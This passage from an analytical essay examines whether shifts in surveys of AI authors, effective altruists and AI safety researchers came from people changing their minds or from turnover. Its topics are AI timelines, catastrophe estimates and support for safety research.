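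For 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Neither difference matters much here, because neither group gave very different dates. Where people had studied mattered more, because those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else and made up about 39% of the people who forecast it in 2023. But even if the 2022 sample had included none of them, adding them in 2023 would have brought the date forward by only about four years.

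People's opinions may also affect whether they reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarmists, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Either bias would distort the results of every survey, but it would produce a change between surveys only if the bias itself changed. Suppose that in both years 38% of all authors gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If those authors were one and a half times as likely as others to answer the 2022 survey, but equally likely to answer the 2023 one, the surveys would have shown a fall from 48% to 38%.

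It's hard to see why views about extinction would have affected who responded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people didn't know they would be asked about extinction. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which AI Impacts treats as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. This somewhat reduces the concern about bias, but it also means that the surveys describe AI authors in general, and we can learn very little from them about AI safety researchers.

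There is very little direct evidence about the people who decline the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts gave them a link to explain why, and 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two said one of their reasons was to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

### How many newcomers it would take

The remaining factor is turnover among the authors. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, so the combined chance of HLMI by any given year is an ordinary mean of the individual chances. The identity for conversion, entry and exit therefore applies to these forecasts.

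The combined chance of HLMI by 2047 was 50% in the 2023 survey and roughly 38% in the 2022 survey, judging from the published points on the 2022 curve. The 13-year drop in the date at which the chance reaches 50% therefore corresponds to a rise of about 12 percentage points. The change looks more dramatic in years because the curve is fairly flat in its upper half. According to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the 2023 curve doesn't reach 80% until 2110.

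Adamczewski also shows how much the headline date depends on the analyst's choices. The 2023 date moves from 2047 to 2073 if the analyst uses the median curve instead of the mean and combines the HLMI question with the one about automating every occupation. These choices can change the size of the drop, but they can't have created it, because the published dates for both years were calculated the same way.

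Suppose no stayer changed their mind and leavers had the same views as stayers. We can then work out what views the newcomers must have held to produce each change on their own.

| Change | Size | Smallest share of newcomers that could explain it | Newcomers' average if half were new | Newcomers' average if four-fifths were new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of HLMI by 2047, 2022 to 2023 | 38% → 50% | 19% | 62% | 53% |
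| Gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10%, 2022 to 2023 | 48% → 38% | 21% | 28% | 36% |
| Wanted more priority for safety research, 2016 to 2022 | 49% → 68% | 37% | 87% | 73% |

The smallest shares assume that newcomers were as extreme as possible. For example, if 19% of the 2023 authors were new, all of them would have had to be certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047 for newcomers alone to explain the change. If fewer than 19% were new, some of the stayers must have changed their minds.

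There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of the share of authors at these venues who are new each year, but it is very probably more than 21%. A researcher who publishes at NeurIPS in 2021, has a paper rejected in 2022 and returns in 2023 counts as leaving in 2022 and as new in 2023. The limits therefore can't prove that anyone changed their mind, and the case that some people did depends on whether newcomers' views could have been different enough to explain the change.

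The best evidence that new authors don't explain the shift in the HLMI date is that forecasts hardly depended on experience. Grace and colleagues divided about 208 of the 2023 respondents into four groups by time in the field and found no significant effect on when they expected HLMI. A sample that size can miss small differences, but one large enough to explain the shift would probably have shown up. If half the authors were new, they would have had to put the chance of HLMI within 20 years 24 points higher than the stayers did. That is about four standard errors, because the spread of individual answers (the middle 70% ranged from 4% to 75%) implies a standard error of about 6 points when comparing the least experienced group with the most experienced.

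New authors aren't always new to the field, though. Someone may work on computer vision for ten years before publishing at one of these venues. The comparison would miss any difference between first-time and established authors that had nothing to do with experience.

### Why a sudden change points to conversion

Turnover usually changes a group's average gradually. It can produce a large change in fourteen months only if it is very high or the newcomers are very unusual.

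High turnover can't explain the shift in the HLMI date by itself, because turnover was presumably high before 2022 too. If each year's new authors had been 24 points more confident than the stayers about HLMI by 2047, the combined date would have fallen steadily from 2016, but it moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. For turnover to explain the shift, authors who were new in 2022 would have to differ sharply from those who were new in 2019 or 2021, and it is hard to think of anything that would change one year's recruits so much without changing their colleagues' views.

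The timing of the samples makes this even less likely. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, after the conferences had accepted that year's papers. The 2023 survey went to people who had published in 2022, so it included hardly anyone whom ChatGPT had drawn into AI research. If ChatGPT and the public debate that followed moved the forecast, it was mainly by changing the minds of existing researchers. The identity would still count some of them as entrants because they hadn't published at the right conferences in 2021.

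The date could conceivably have stayed flat before 2022 because two movements cancelled out, with newcomers pulling it earlier while established authors grew more sceptical. The combined date of the 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues matched between 2016 and 2019 moved later, which hints at this, although chance could explain it. But for the date then to drop suddenly, established authors would have had to stop growing more sceptical, which is also a change in their thinking.

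Most of the 13-year drop therefore probably came from people changing their minds. The speed of the drop doesn't show that the change was well founded or that it lasted, since a burst of publicity can sway many people at once and its effect can then fade.

### The fall in concern

The drop from 48% to 38% was just as quick, but other explanations for it are stronger.

Newcomers to the field are an unlikely cause, because they seem to be more worried than people who have been in it longer. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of all participants gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The share was 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% among those with at least ten, and 48% among those with at least twenty. About half the sample had five years or more, so the share among the rest must have been a little over 60%. If newcomers had the same views in earlier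 years, their arrival should have *raised* average concern.

Respondents who quit partway through are a more serious problem. In 2023, 95% finished the survey, and AI Impacts argues convincingly that so few dropouts could hardly have affected the answers. But in 2022 only 73% finished, and 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023.

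If the 179 people missing in 2022 were less worried than those who answered, the 48% figure is too high. This would explain the entire fall only if about 7% of them would have given extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which seems unrealistically low. If 30% would have done so, the true figure for 2022 was about 44%, which would explain more than two-fifths of the fall.

The questionnaire had also changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions some new questions and changes to the order and flow of the questionnaire. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents about dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. That might have led some of them to count their worries as "on balance bad" instead of "extremely bad". AI Impacts chose that half at random, so anyone with the individual answers could test this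 by comparing the two halves.

Other measures of concern hardly changed. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. The median answers to two questions that were more directly about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power were 5% and 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, so the change was mostly among people who had given high numbers. Some of them may well have become less worried, but the surveys are weak evidence that many did.

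AI authors surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those surveyed earlier, but they didn't give more weight to a catastrophe or show noticeably more support for safety research.

### The slow rise in support for safety research

The rise from 49% to 68% took six years, so turnover could explain much more of it. In 2023, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. If the 2022 sample was similar, more than half of its respondents had started after the 2016 survey. If 70% were new and the rest had not changed their minds, the rise would require 76% of the new respondents to want safety research prioritized more. That is plausible, because they would have trained while AI safety was becoming a more familiar subject.

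People changing their minds could explain the shift equally well. According to AI Impacts, the share answering "more" was 35% in both years, while "much more" rose from 14% to 33% and "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. A fresh sample would show the same results whether many people moved up one step, from "about the same" to "more" and from "more" to "much more", or those who saw no need for change left and enthusiasts replaced them.

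The wording may also hide some of the change. Respondents said how much society should prioritise safety research *relative to how much it is currently prioritised*. Safety research grew between 2016 and 2022, so someone with a fixed idea of the right amount should have become less likely to ask for more. If respondents took that growth into account, their support for safety research rose by more than the 19 points measured.

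The definition of safety research didn't drift in the same way, because the question stated it and gave examples. In 2023, half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias in AI models. The added example made no significant difference to their answers, so Grace and colleagues combined the two groups.

### Career length and newer surveys

Analysts could learn more from the surveys about whether researchers changed their minds by using what respondents reported about their careers. Some respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If both files include years of experience alongside the forecasts, an analyst could compare the forecasts of people who started in their area at about the same time across the two surveys.

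People with at least five years' experience in mid-2022 and people with at least a little over six in October 2023 belong to roughly the same cohorts. If the combined forecast date for HLMI also moved about 13 years earlier between these two groups, newcomers to the field could not be the reason. Departures still might be, but only if very large numbers of sceptics had left within fourteen months. Grace and colleagues report breakdowns by experience only for 2023, so we can't make this comparison from them.

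Some people may also have answered both the 2022 survey and the next one, forming a small panel. If half of the 738 people who answered in 2022 had published again that year at one of the six venues, and they replied to the next survey at the usual rate of 15%, about 55 people would have answered both. That is slightly more than the 49 whom Zhang and colleagues matched. Linking their answers would require access to the original contact records, and fewer than 55 would have forecast HLMI both times because each survey assigned many questions at random.

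AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they don't seem to have appeared yet. They would show whether the forecast date stayed near 2047 after the excitement of 2023, though not whether the same people had kept their new views.

A more recent survey can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 2023 survey because the questions differed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, but AI Impacts had asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally.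 Someone could now favour slowing the most advanced projects and still give the same answer to the 2023 question as before.

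## Comparing newcomers with long-standing members in the effective altruism surveys

The surveys of the EA community have recorded when each person joined, information that is mostly missing from the published results of the AI author surveys. Since 2015 they have also covered how much priority respondents think AI should get, and one analysis matched the same people's answers across two surveys. The EA surveys are therefore the best available data for comparing newcomers with long-standing members, although most respondents don't work on AI safety.

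Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Nobody has a list of effective altruists to sample randomly from, so the organisers spread the survey through newsletters, forums and EA organisations. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* compared respondents to the 2020 survey by the link they had followed and by how willing they seemed to respond, to see how much uneven sampling could affect the results.

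A change in who answers the survey could slightly affect the results on AI. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, members of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, had 2.5 times the odds of other respondents of rating AI risk the top priority, other things being equal. If 20% of non-members gave it that rating, about 38% of members would. Doubling LessWrong members' share of the sample from 10% to 20% would then raise the overall figure by about two percentage points, even if nobody had changed their mind.

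### The 184 people who answered twice

Hurford and Barnett (2017) tested whether, as many EAs believed, people arrive caring about global poverty and shift towards AI after more exposure to the movement's ideas. They used encrypted email addresses to find 184 people who had answered both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, then counted how many had raised or lowered the priority they gave each cause.

Of the 184 people, 36 (19.57%) moved up and 7 (3.80%) moved down on rating AI as a top or near-top priority. On rating AI as the top priority, 24 (13.04%) moved up and 13 (7.07%) moved down.

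McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a split like this could be chance. It ignores everyone who gave the same answer both times. If the group's view hasn't changed and people switch only because of random error, about as many should move up as down. With u people moving up and d moving down, the test statistic is

(u − d)² / (u + d)

By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20. The results for AI and global poverty are as follows.

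| Rating | Moved up | Moved down | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a top or near-top priority | 36 | 7 | 19.6 |
| AI as the top priority | 24 | 13 | 3.3 |
| Poverty as a top or near-top priority | 9 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Poverty as the top priority | 11 | 35 | 12.5 |

Random switching would produce a figure as high as 19.6 about once in 100,000 tries, so the first result is clearly more than chance. The rise in people calling AI *the* top priority could be due to chance, because random switching would produce a split that uneven about one time in 14.

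Poverty shows the opposite pattern. Many people stopped calling it the top priority, but at least 18 of those 35 still rated it near the top, and the fall in the broader measure could easily be chance. So people who changed their views probably tended to add AI to their serious priorities rather than replace poverty with it, though some of them no longer ranked poverty first.

Thirty-six people moved up to giving AI a top or near-top rating and seven moved down, a net rise of 29 people, or 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 9 to 22). This is direct evidence of conversion, but it doesn't mean that all 36 were lasting converts. If all seven downward moves were random error, about seven of the upward moves probably were too, which leaves 29. The test also can't show whether ratings rose because respondents as a group came to understand "AI" differently.

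A bigger doubt is how well the 184 represent everyone else. According to Hurford's *EA Survey 2018 Series: How Long Do EAs Stay in EA?*, only 16% of the self-identified EAs who gave an email address in 2015 appeared in the 2017 survey with the same address. If the share giving AI a top or near-top rating had fallen by three points among the other 84%, the 16-point rise would have been cancelled out. There is no particular reason to think this happened, and many of the missing people had probably changed their email address or not given one. But people who keep answering a community's surveys are likely to be its more involved members, who tend to favour AI.

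### Veterans and newcomers in one survey

Hurford and Barnett also split the whole 2017 sample into veterans, who had learned about EA by 2013, and people who had learned about it later. About half the veterans rated AI a top or near-top priority, as did a smaller share of the later group. Veterans were far less likely than the later group to give poverty the same rating, though most still did.

This comparison uses many more people than the matched one, but it is much harder to interpret. Suppose 35% of newcomers and 50% of veterans favour AI. Veterans might also have started at 35%, and some later changed their minds. They might have favoured AI more from the beginning, perhaps because people found EA through different websites in its early years. Or the veterans who didn't favour AI might have left.

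Departures alone could produce the whole gap if people who didn't favour AI left at a much higher rate than those who did. If 200 people joined by 2013 and 70 of them favoured AI, support started at 35%. If 10 of those 70 supporters and 70 of the other 130 people then left, 60 of the remaining 120 would favour AI, which is 50%, even if nobody changed their mind.

Comparing the two methods across causes shows that they often agree, but not always.

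| Cause | Net change among the 184 | Veterans compared with newcomers in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +29 | More support |
| Global poverty | −8 | Less support |
| Politics | −13 | Less support |
| Animal welfare | Upward | No significant difference |

Support for animal welfare rose among people who answered twice, but the 2017 survey alone showed no sign of the change. This could happen if newer members already supported animal welfare as much as long-standing members had come to.

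### How the poverty result reversed

In the 2017 survey, newcomers cared more about poverty than veterans did, but Hurford and Barnett found the opposite when they went back to the 2015 survey. Only the 2017 result fits the familiar story that people lose interest in poverty the longer they stay.

Support for work on poverty fell among the 184 people matched over the two years after 2015, at least as measured by how many called it the top priority. Someone who expected newcomers to come to think like the veterans of 2015 would have predicted that support would grow.

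The reversal could happen without anybody changing their mind, if later recruits held different views from earlier ones. Suppose that in both surveys 65% of veterans and 60% of people who joined in 2014 and 2015 favour poverty as a cause. Newcomers are then five points below veterans in the first survey. If an equal number of people join in 2016 and 2017, and 80% of them favour poverty, then 70% of all newcomers favour it in the second survey, five points above the veterans.

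Hurford and Barnett saw this problem and concluded that the data were "not entirely clear" on whether people move away from poverty as a cause over time. They were more confident about AI because both methods gave the same result, and they suggested that exposure to EA makes people more inclined to support AI safety. The matched data do support the claim that people moved towards AI. They are weaker evidence that exposure to EA caused the move, because of the age-period-cohort problem. People outside EA also heard more about AI between 2015 and 2017, and nobody gave the same questions to a comparison group of them.

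### Several surveys side by side

Within each EA survey from 2015 to 2020, respondents who had been in EA longer tended to give more support to longtermist causes, such as AI risk, and less to near-term ones, such as poverty. New members in each survey were also generally more longtermist than new members in the previous one. These patterns were fairly regular, apart from some small groups of early joiners in 2017.

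Together, these two trends imply that each intake changed more than any single survey would show. Suppose 20% of the people who join in 2015 favour longtermist causes when they join, and 30% of those who join in 2019 do. If support among the 2015 intake has risen to 45% by 2019, that year's survey shows a gap of 15 points between the two intakes, although support among the 2015 intake has risen by 25 points.

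The surveys also make it unlikely that long-standing members held different views from the start. In 2015, members of every intake, including the oldest, leaned strongly towards near-term causes. The early joiners who looked strongly longtermist a few years later had mostly not answered that way when first surveyed. The main remaining explanations are that members changed their minds, that members who favoured near-term causes left, and that the questionnaire changed. From 2018 the survey listed biosecurity and nuclear security separately, which gave people more ways to express support for longtermist causes, so some of the large jump between 2015 and 2018 may come from the new options.

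Time in the movement may also matter less than how involved people are. In the 2020 survey, self-described engagement was more clearly linked to people's priorities than their years in EA were. Among people with the same level of engagement, new and long-standing members gave broadly similar ratings. Going to more events and reading more may convince people that AI matters. But people already convinced may get more involved because there are more jobs and grants for them, while those who would rather work on poverty lose interest. One EA Forum commenter knew many people who had drifted away for that reason.

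The share of respondents who were highly engaged also rose, from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. Highly engaged people rate AI risk higher than others do, but an 11-point rise in their share would lift the average rating by only about a ninth of the gap between the two groups. Ratings of AI risk also rose within both groups over those years, so the change in who responded can't fully explain the rise in the average.

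By 2024, AI risk and global health and poverty were the two top-rated causes. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the answers of roughly 1,850 people. About 70% rated each of the two a top or near-top priority. AI risk was the top priority for 35%, and global health and poverty for 30%. Poverty had been well ahead in 2015, but AI's average rating rose steadily after that.

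The survey's analysts have repeatedly warned that these averages can move without anyone changing their mind. Rethink Charity did so in 2019, when climate change overtook AI risk as the cause with the second most top-priority ratings. Without panel data, it could not tell whether long-standing members had changed their preferences, EA had recruited more people worried about the climate, or the survey had reached a different part of the community.

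### What people said about their own changes

The 2019 survey also asked people whether they now prioritised a different cause than when they first got involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said yes. Among those who had changed, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future.

The analysts inferred the second of these figures from a different question, because people weren't asked which cause they had moved to. That question required everyone to choose one of five broad areas, and 41% of the whole sample chose the long-term future. This implies that about 31% of the people who hadn't changed cause also chose it. The difference between that and the 54% among people who had changed is still large.

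Of the respondents who chose the long-term future, 55% said they had changed cause since joining EA, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Some of the 55% may have switched between two longtermist causes, for instance from nuclear war to AI, rather than converting to longtermism. But if most did convert, a large part of longtermism's support in 2019 came from people who had joined EA with other priorities.

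People who had changed cause had been in EA for 3.6 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for people who hadn't. If members kept switching at a steady rate, this gap should be much larger. Its small size suggests that many people switch soon after they arrive, although it could also mean that people who switch tend to leave sooner. If they do switch early, many will do so before they first take an annual survey, and their changes of mind will look like a difference between one year's recruits and the next.

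Self-reports depend on people's memory of what they used to think, which is unreliable. They also miss people who have left the movement. Someone who arrived worried about AI, decided that poverty mattered more and left to work for a development charity probably wouldn't take the survey, so it wouldn't record their shift away from AI.

### How many people leave, and whether they disagreed

Estimates of how many people stay in EA vary widely. Hurford matched email addresses across surveys and found 16% of the 2015 respondents in 2017 and 15% in 2018. Of those who gave an address in 2017, 27% reappeared in 2018. These figures are better seen as measures of how often people take the survey twice with the same address.

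Hurford put more trust in a comparison that doesn't need addresses. Everyone who took the 2015 survey must have joined by then, so he compared the number of respondents that year with the number in 2018 who said they had joined by 2015. Repeating this for the 2014 survey suggested that about 60% of members were still involved after four or five years. People who joined early but missed the first survey can make this figure too high if they answer a later one. A commenter pointed out that people who are still involved but tired of surveys make it too low, and Hurford agreed that the two errors make the true rate hard to estimate.

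Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give away part of their income, found that 5.8% of them stopped donating each year. At that rate, about 74% would still be donating after five years, but this estimate extrapolates from one year's data. Members can also keep donating after losing all contact with the movement.

If 60% is about right, around one member in ten leaves each year. That is enough to affect the averages considerably if people who leave have different views from those who stay. Overall retention was also 60% in the earlier example, where departures explained the whole gap between veterans and newcomers. Explaining the gap that way required very different departure rates, with 14% of AI's supporters leaving compared with 54% of everyone else.

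Hurford guessed that most people leave for ordinary reasons, such as graduating, moving house or having children. Disagreement also plays some part. In 2019, having different cause preferences was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in EA over the previous year. In a smaller survey in the winter of 2023–24, 16% of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community said its focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason.

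The 2024 survey asked people how likely they were to still be involved in three years. Those who rated AI risk highly were more satisfied with the community, but their answers to this question were almost the same as everyone else's. The survey only covered people who were still involved, and the angriest critics may have already left. Departures have probably raised average support for AI somewhat, but it would be surprising if they had produced a difference as large as 14% versus 54%.

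### Matching people after 2017

No published analysis since 2017 seems to have tracked how the same people rate AI over time, though the organisers could have done one. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022) says that people who had taken the 2020 survey and shared their data with the Centre for Effective Altruism could log in and have some of their old answers filled in, so the organisers could link at least those people's records. A study of changing opinions should not pre-fill the opinion questions, because people who can see their old answer may leave it as it is.

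Analysts did match people to answer a different question, which was how the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 affected the community. FTX's founder was one of EA's main donors. The analysts compared satisfaction soon after the collapse with satisfaction about a year later. On a ten-point scale, it fell by 0.22 points between the full samples and by 0.41 among the people they could match. Both estimates are too imprecise for the difference between them to mean much. The matched people were more satisfied than the full sample in both years, which is another sign that people who can be traced from survey to survey aren't typical.

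That study also compared memories with records. Shortly after the collapse, the matched people rated their satisfaction at 7.4 on average. Asked a year later how satisfied they had been at that time, they gave an average of 6.9. They may have been thinking of a slightly later date, when more of the scandal had come out. If they misremembered, an error of half a point over one year is bigger than the change the study was trying to measure. The people who described their change of cause in 2019 were mostly looking back further than a year.

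### How well EA members stand in for AI safety workers

Most people who answer the EA surveys don't work on AI safety, and many would rather the movement spent its money on other causes. In 2024, respondents said they would give, on average, 35% of EA's resources to longtermist causes, 37% to near-term causes that help people and 24% to near-term causes that help animals. Even highly engaged respondents would give only 39% to longtermist causes, a category that includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

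Looking only at the most involved members doesn't settle what the core of the community thinks. In 2024 the company AE Studio ran separate surveys of EAs and of alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the EA sample as almost entirely highly engaged, yet these respondents were less enthusiastic about longtermist causes than the EA Survey would suggest. The EA Survey's analysts replied that their own data included more than 500 people working for EA organisations and 800 doing direct work, and that these people did favour longtermist causes. The two teams had recruited through different channels. AE Studio also asked how *promising* each cause was, so respondents could rate them all highly, while the EA Survey asks how much priority each should get.

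The questions also limit what we can learn about debates inside AI safety, because a high rating for AI risk doesn't show which argument for worrying about AI a person accepts. If thousands of EAs had stopped expecting a sudden leap in AI capabilities and started expecting a gradual loss of control, their ratings might not have changed.

The surveys are more useful for learning where AI safety's recruits come from. Most of the 36 people who raised AI to a top or near-top priority between 2015 and 2017 were probably not working on it in 2015, since they didn't yet rank it that highly. A study of effective altruism would count any of them who later took a job in the field as having changed their minds, while a study of AI safety would count them only as new arrivals.

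## Surveys of AI safety researchers themselves

People who work on AI safety or attend its conferences have answered at least half a dozen surveys since 2008. No two surveys used the same question with the same kind of sample, so they can't form a series like the surveys of AI authors. They support some narrower conclusions about timelines, and one included a direct question about whether researchers' views had changed.

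### Estimates of the risk

Four of the surveys asked for the probability of a catastrophe. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) polled attendees at a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to researchers at a dozen safety and governance organisations and to some independent researchers. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to people at six organisations and to some who had recently left OpenAI. The fourth survey went to attendees of the February 2026 summit where MacAskill ran his small poll, and its organisers published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

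| Date | Answers | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | Human extinction caused by superintelligent AI by 2100 | 5% | – |
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | A drastically less valuable future because humanity did too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| May 2021 | Same people | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
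| February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The medians have risen about fivefold since 2008, but that doesn't necessarily mean concern grew that much. The biggest jump came in the nine months between the 2020 and 2021 surveys, and Bensinger's questions should if anything have produced lower numbers, because they left out the deliberate misuse of AI.

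Part of that jump came from a change in who answered. Among people who named their employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier one. The five from MIRI averaged 80% on the second question, and the 22 from other organisations averaged 28%. Removing the five lowers the overall mean from 40% to about 35%, which accounts for 5 of the 17 points between the two surveys. Some people who didn't name an employer may also have worked at MIRI, so the effect could be larger.

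The format and wording of the questions probably mattered too. Clarke and his colleagues offered a list of options, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger asked for a number. "Drastically less than it could have been" may also sound more likely than "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases meant roughly the same thing in the surveys. And Bensinger had just argued on the EA Forum that someone else's estimate was too low, which could have influenced respondents who had followed the discussion.

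The 2026 question covered extinction from any cause, not just AI, but only up to 2100. Respondents also disagreed about what the question meant. One didn't count humans as disempowered if their considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

Bensinger also compared the results with a 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a permanent, drastic loss of value from unsolved technical problems. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations gave a figure above 10% on the closest question. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample would produce a result that low only about one time in 40. Bensinger thought the gap partly reflected shifts in the field since 2017, but also that the prediction might have been wrong when it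 was made. Nobody had measured opinion in 2017, so the data can't show that it changed.

FHI may also have polled its own staff around 2014. A LessWrong commenter later cited an image from that time as evidence that most staff were "pretty optimistic" about AI. There doesn't seem to be a published account of what they were asked or how many answered.

### Timelines

A trend is easier to see in forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports an informal poll at an FHI conference on machine intelligence that January. Attendees were asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Thirty-five people, about 41% of attendees, replied. According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, their median date for a 50% chance was 2050,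 and the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080.

At the 2026 summit, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Several respondents said this definition made their dates later because it included manual work. A looser definition is therefore unlikely to explain why the median date moved 17 years earlier.

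At least half of the people polled in 2011 gave a date of 2050 or later, while nobody in the published 2026 results gave a date after 2045. Anyone from that half who also appears in the 2026 results must have brought their forecast forward by at least five years. The rest of that half had left, weren't invited, didn't answer, or didn't share their answers. Someone with both lists of names could count how many people are on both, but after fifteen years of growth there may be very few.

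A survey from 2024 doesn't help much to date the change. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked roughly 125 alignment researchers how strongly they agreed that AGI would arrive within five years, and most didn't expect it. Most of the summit's attendees didn't think AGI was likely by 2030 either, since only 22% gave it at least a 50% chance. A researcher's median date could have moved from 2045 to 2034 between the surveys, and they would have been in the majority both times.

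Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict the community's views, and they wrongly predicted that it expected AGI within five years. This is a good reason to distrust even insiders' impressions of how opinion is changing. People could come to believe that everyone's timelines had shortened when hardly anyone's had. If some of them then deferred to this imagined consensus, their own timelines would shorten too.

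### Sampling a field with no membership list

There is no membership list of AI safety researchers to sample from, so anyone who surveys them has to find another way to reach them. Bensinger relied partly on representatives who passed the questions on to colleagues. At OpenAI, the survey went to a Slack channel of 85 people with a request to answer only if they fitted the description. The number of people invited, 117, is therefore an estimate, and so is the 38% response rate.

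Recruiting respondents through organisations causes a further problem, because organisations grow at different rates. Suppose one organisation has 20 researchers who put the risk at 70% on average, and another has 30 who put it at 20%. The average across all 50 is 40%. If the second organisation grows to 130 people and its average stays the same, the overall average falls to 27%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey that invited 20 people from each organisation both times would not show this fall, because its average would be 45% in both years. It would also leave out any organisation founded between the two surveys. Nobody can repeat Bensinger's survey with the same six organisations, because FHI closed in 2024.

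AE Studio's *survey for alignment researchers*, which produced the 2024 data, reached different people from Bensinger's survey because it recruited volunteers through an open call on a forum, offering a donation to charity for each response. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. The other 60% had mostly arrived since early 2022, so few of them could have answered the surveys of 2020 or 2021. Nobody who named their employer worked at MIRI or DeepMind, both of which Bensinger had approached. Even if the 2024 survey had repeated Bensinger's questions word for word, these differences in who responded could easily have changed the results.

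Interviewers can also choose people because they disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study published by the research organisation FAR AI, interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer looked for varied opinions and backgrounds, seniority and ease of access, but couldn't get anyone from MIRI. Each interview covered when the first human-level AI would arrive, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how likely that was. The questions changed gradually during the project.

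Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Not everyone discussed every topic, so 41% is not a reliable estimate of how much of the sample accepts the story, let alone how much of the field does. The interviews are more useful for showing how widely expectations about the speed of takeoff varied. David Krueger thought it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to out-of-control superhuman AI in under a month, while Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

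The 2026 summit has the opposite problem, because its organisers invited people they considered leaders and key thinkers. One commenter thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter also objected that, before answering the survey, some guests had read memos by prominent people urging more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources devoted to addressing that danger. The organisers accepted that the memos could have had some effect, but thought it was smaller than the commenter suggested because many attendees would already have considered the question. A survey before the memos went out could have measured how many people they persuaded.

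The surveys did not consistently ask when people joined, which makes it harder to separate newcomers from long-standing members. The 2024 survey asked how long people had been involved, and Berg and colleagues released the anonymised data, so anyone can compare the two groups within that year. Bensinger asked about employers and type of work. The published summit results split some answers by people's timelines, but not by experience.

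Bensinger's survey could still become the start of a panel. The original responses included names, which Bensinger removed before publishing, so it should be possible to find at least some of the 44 respondents and ask them the same two questions again.

### Researchers who said their view had changed

The most direct evidence that safety researchers changed their minds comes from the August 2020 survey. In it, 69% of respondents said they gave a lower probability to a scenario based on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* than they had in their first year in AI safety or governance. In that scenario, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of taking over the world.

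Each person compared their current view with their own earlier one, so this result doesn't depend on comparing different samples. If all 75 respondents answered the question, about 52 had lowered their estimate. Even if none of the 60 people who didn't reply had lowered theirs, those 52 would be 39% of everyone invited.

In a discussion around 2019, by contrast, the alignment researcher Daniel Filan had said his impression was that much of the shift in the field's arguments was "different people writing about it rather than people changing their minds". Both could be true if newcomers wrote most of the new arguments while older members quietly gave less weight to the old ones. But the survey makes it hard to believe that only the field's membership changed.

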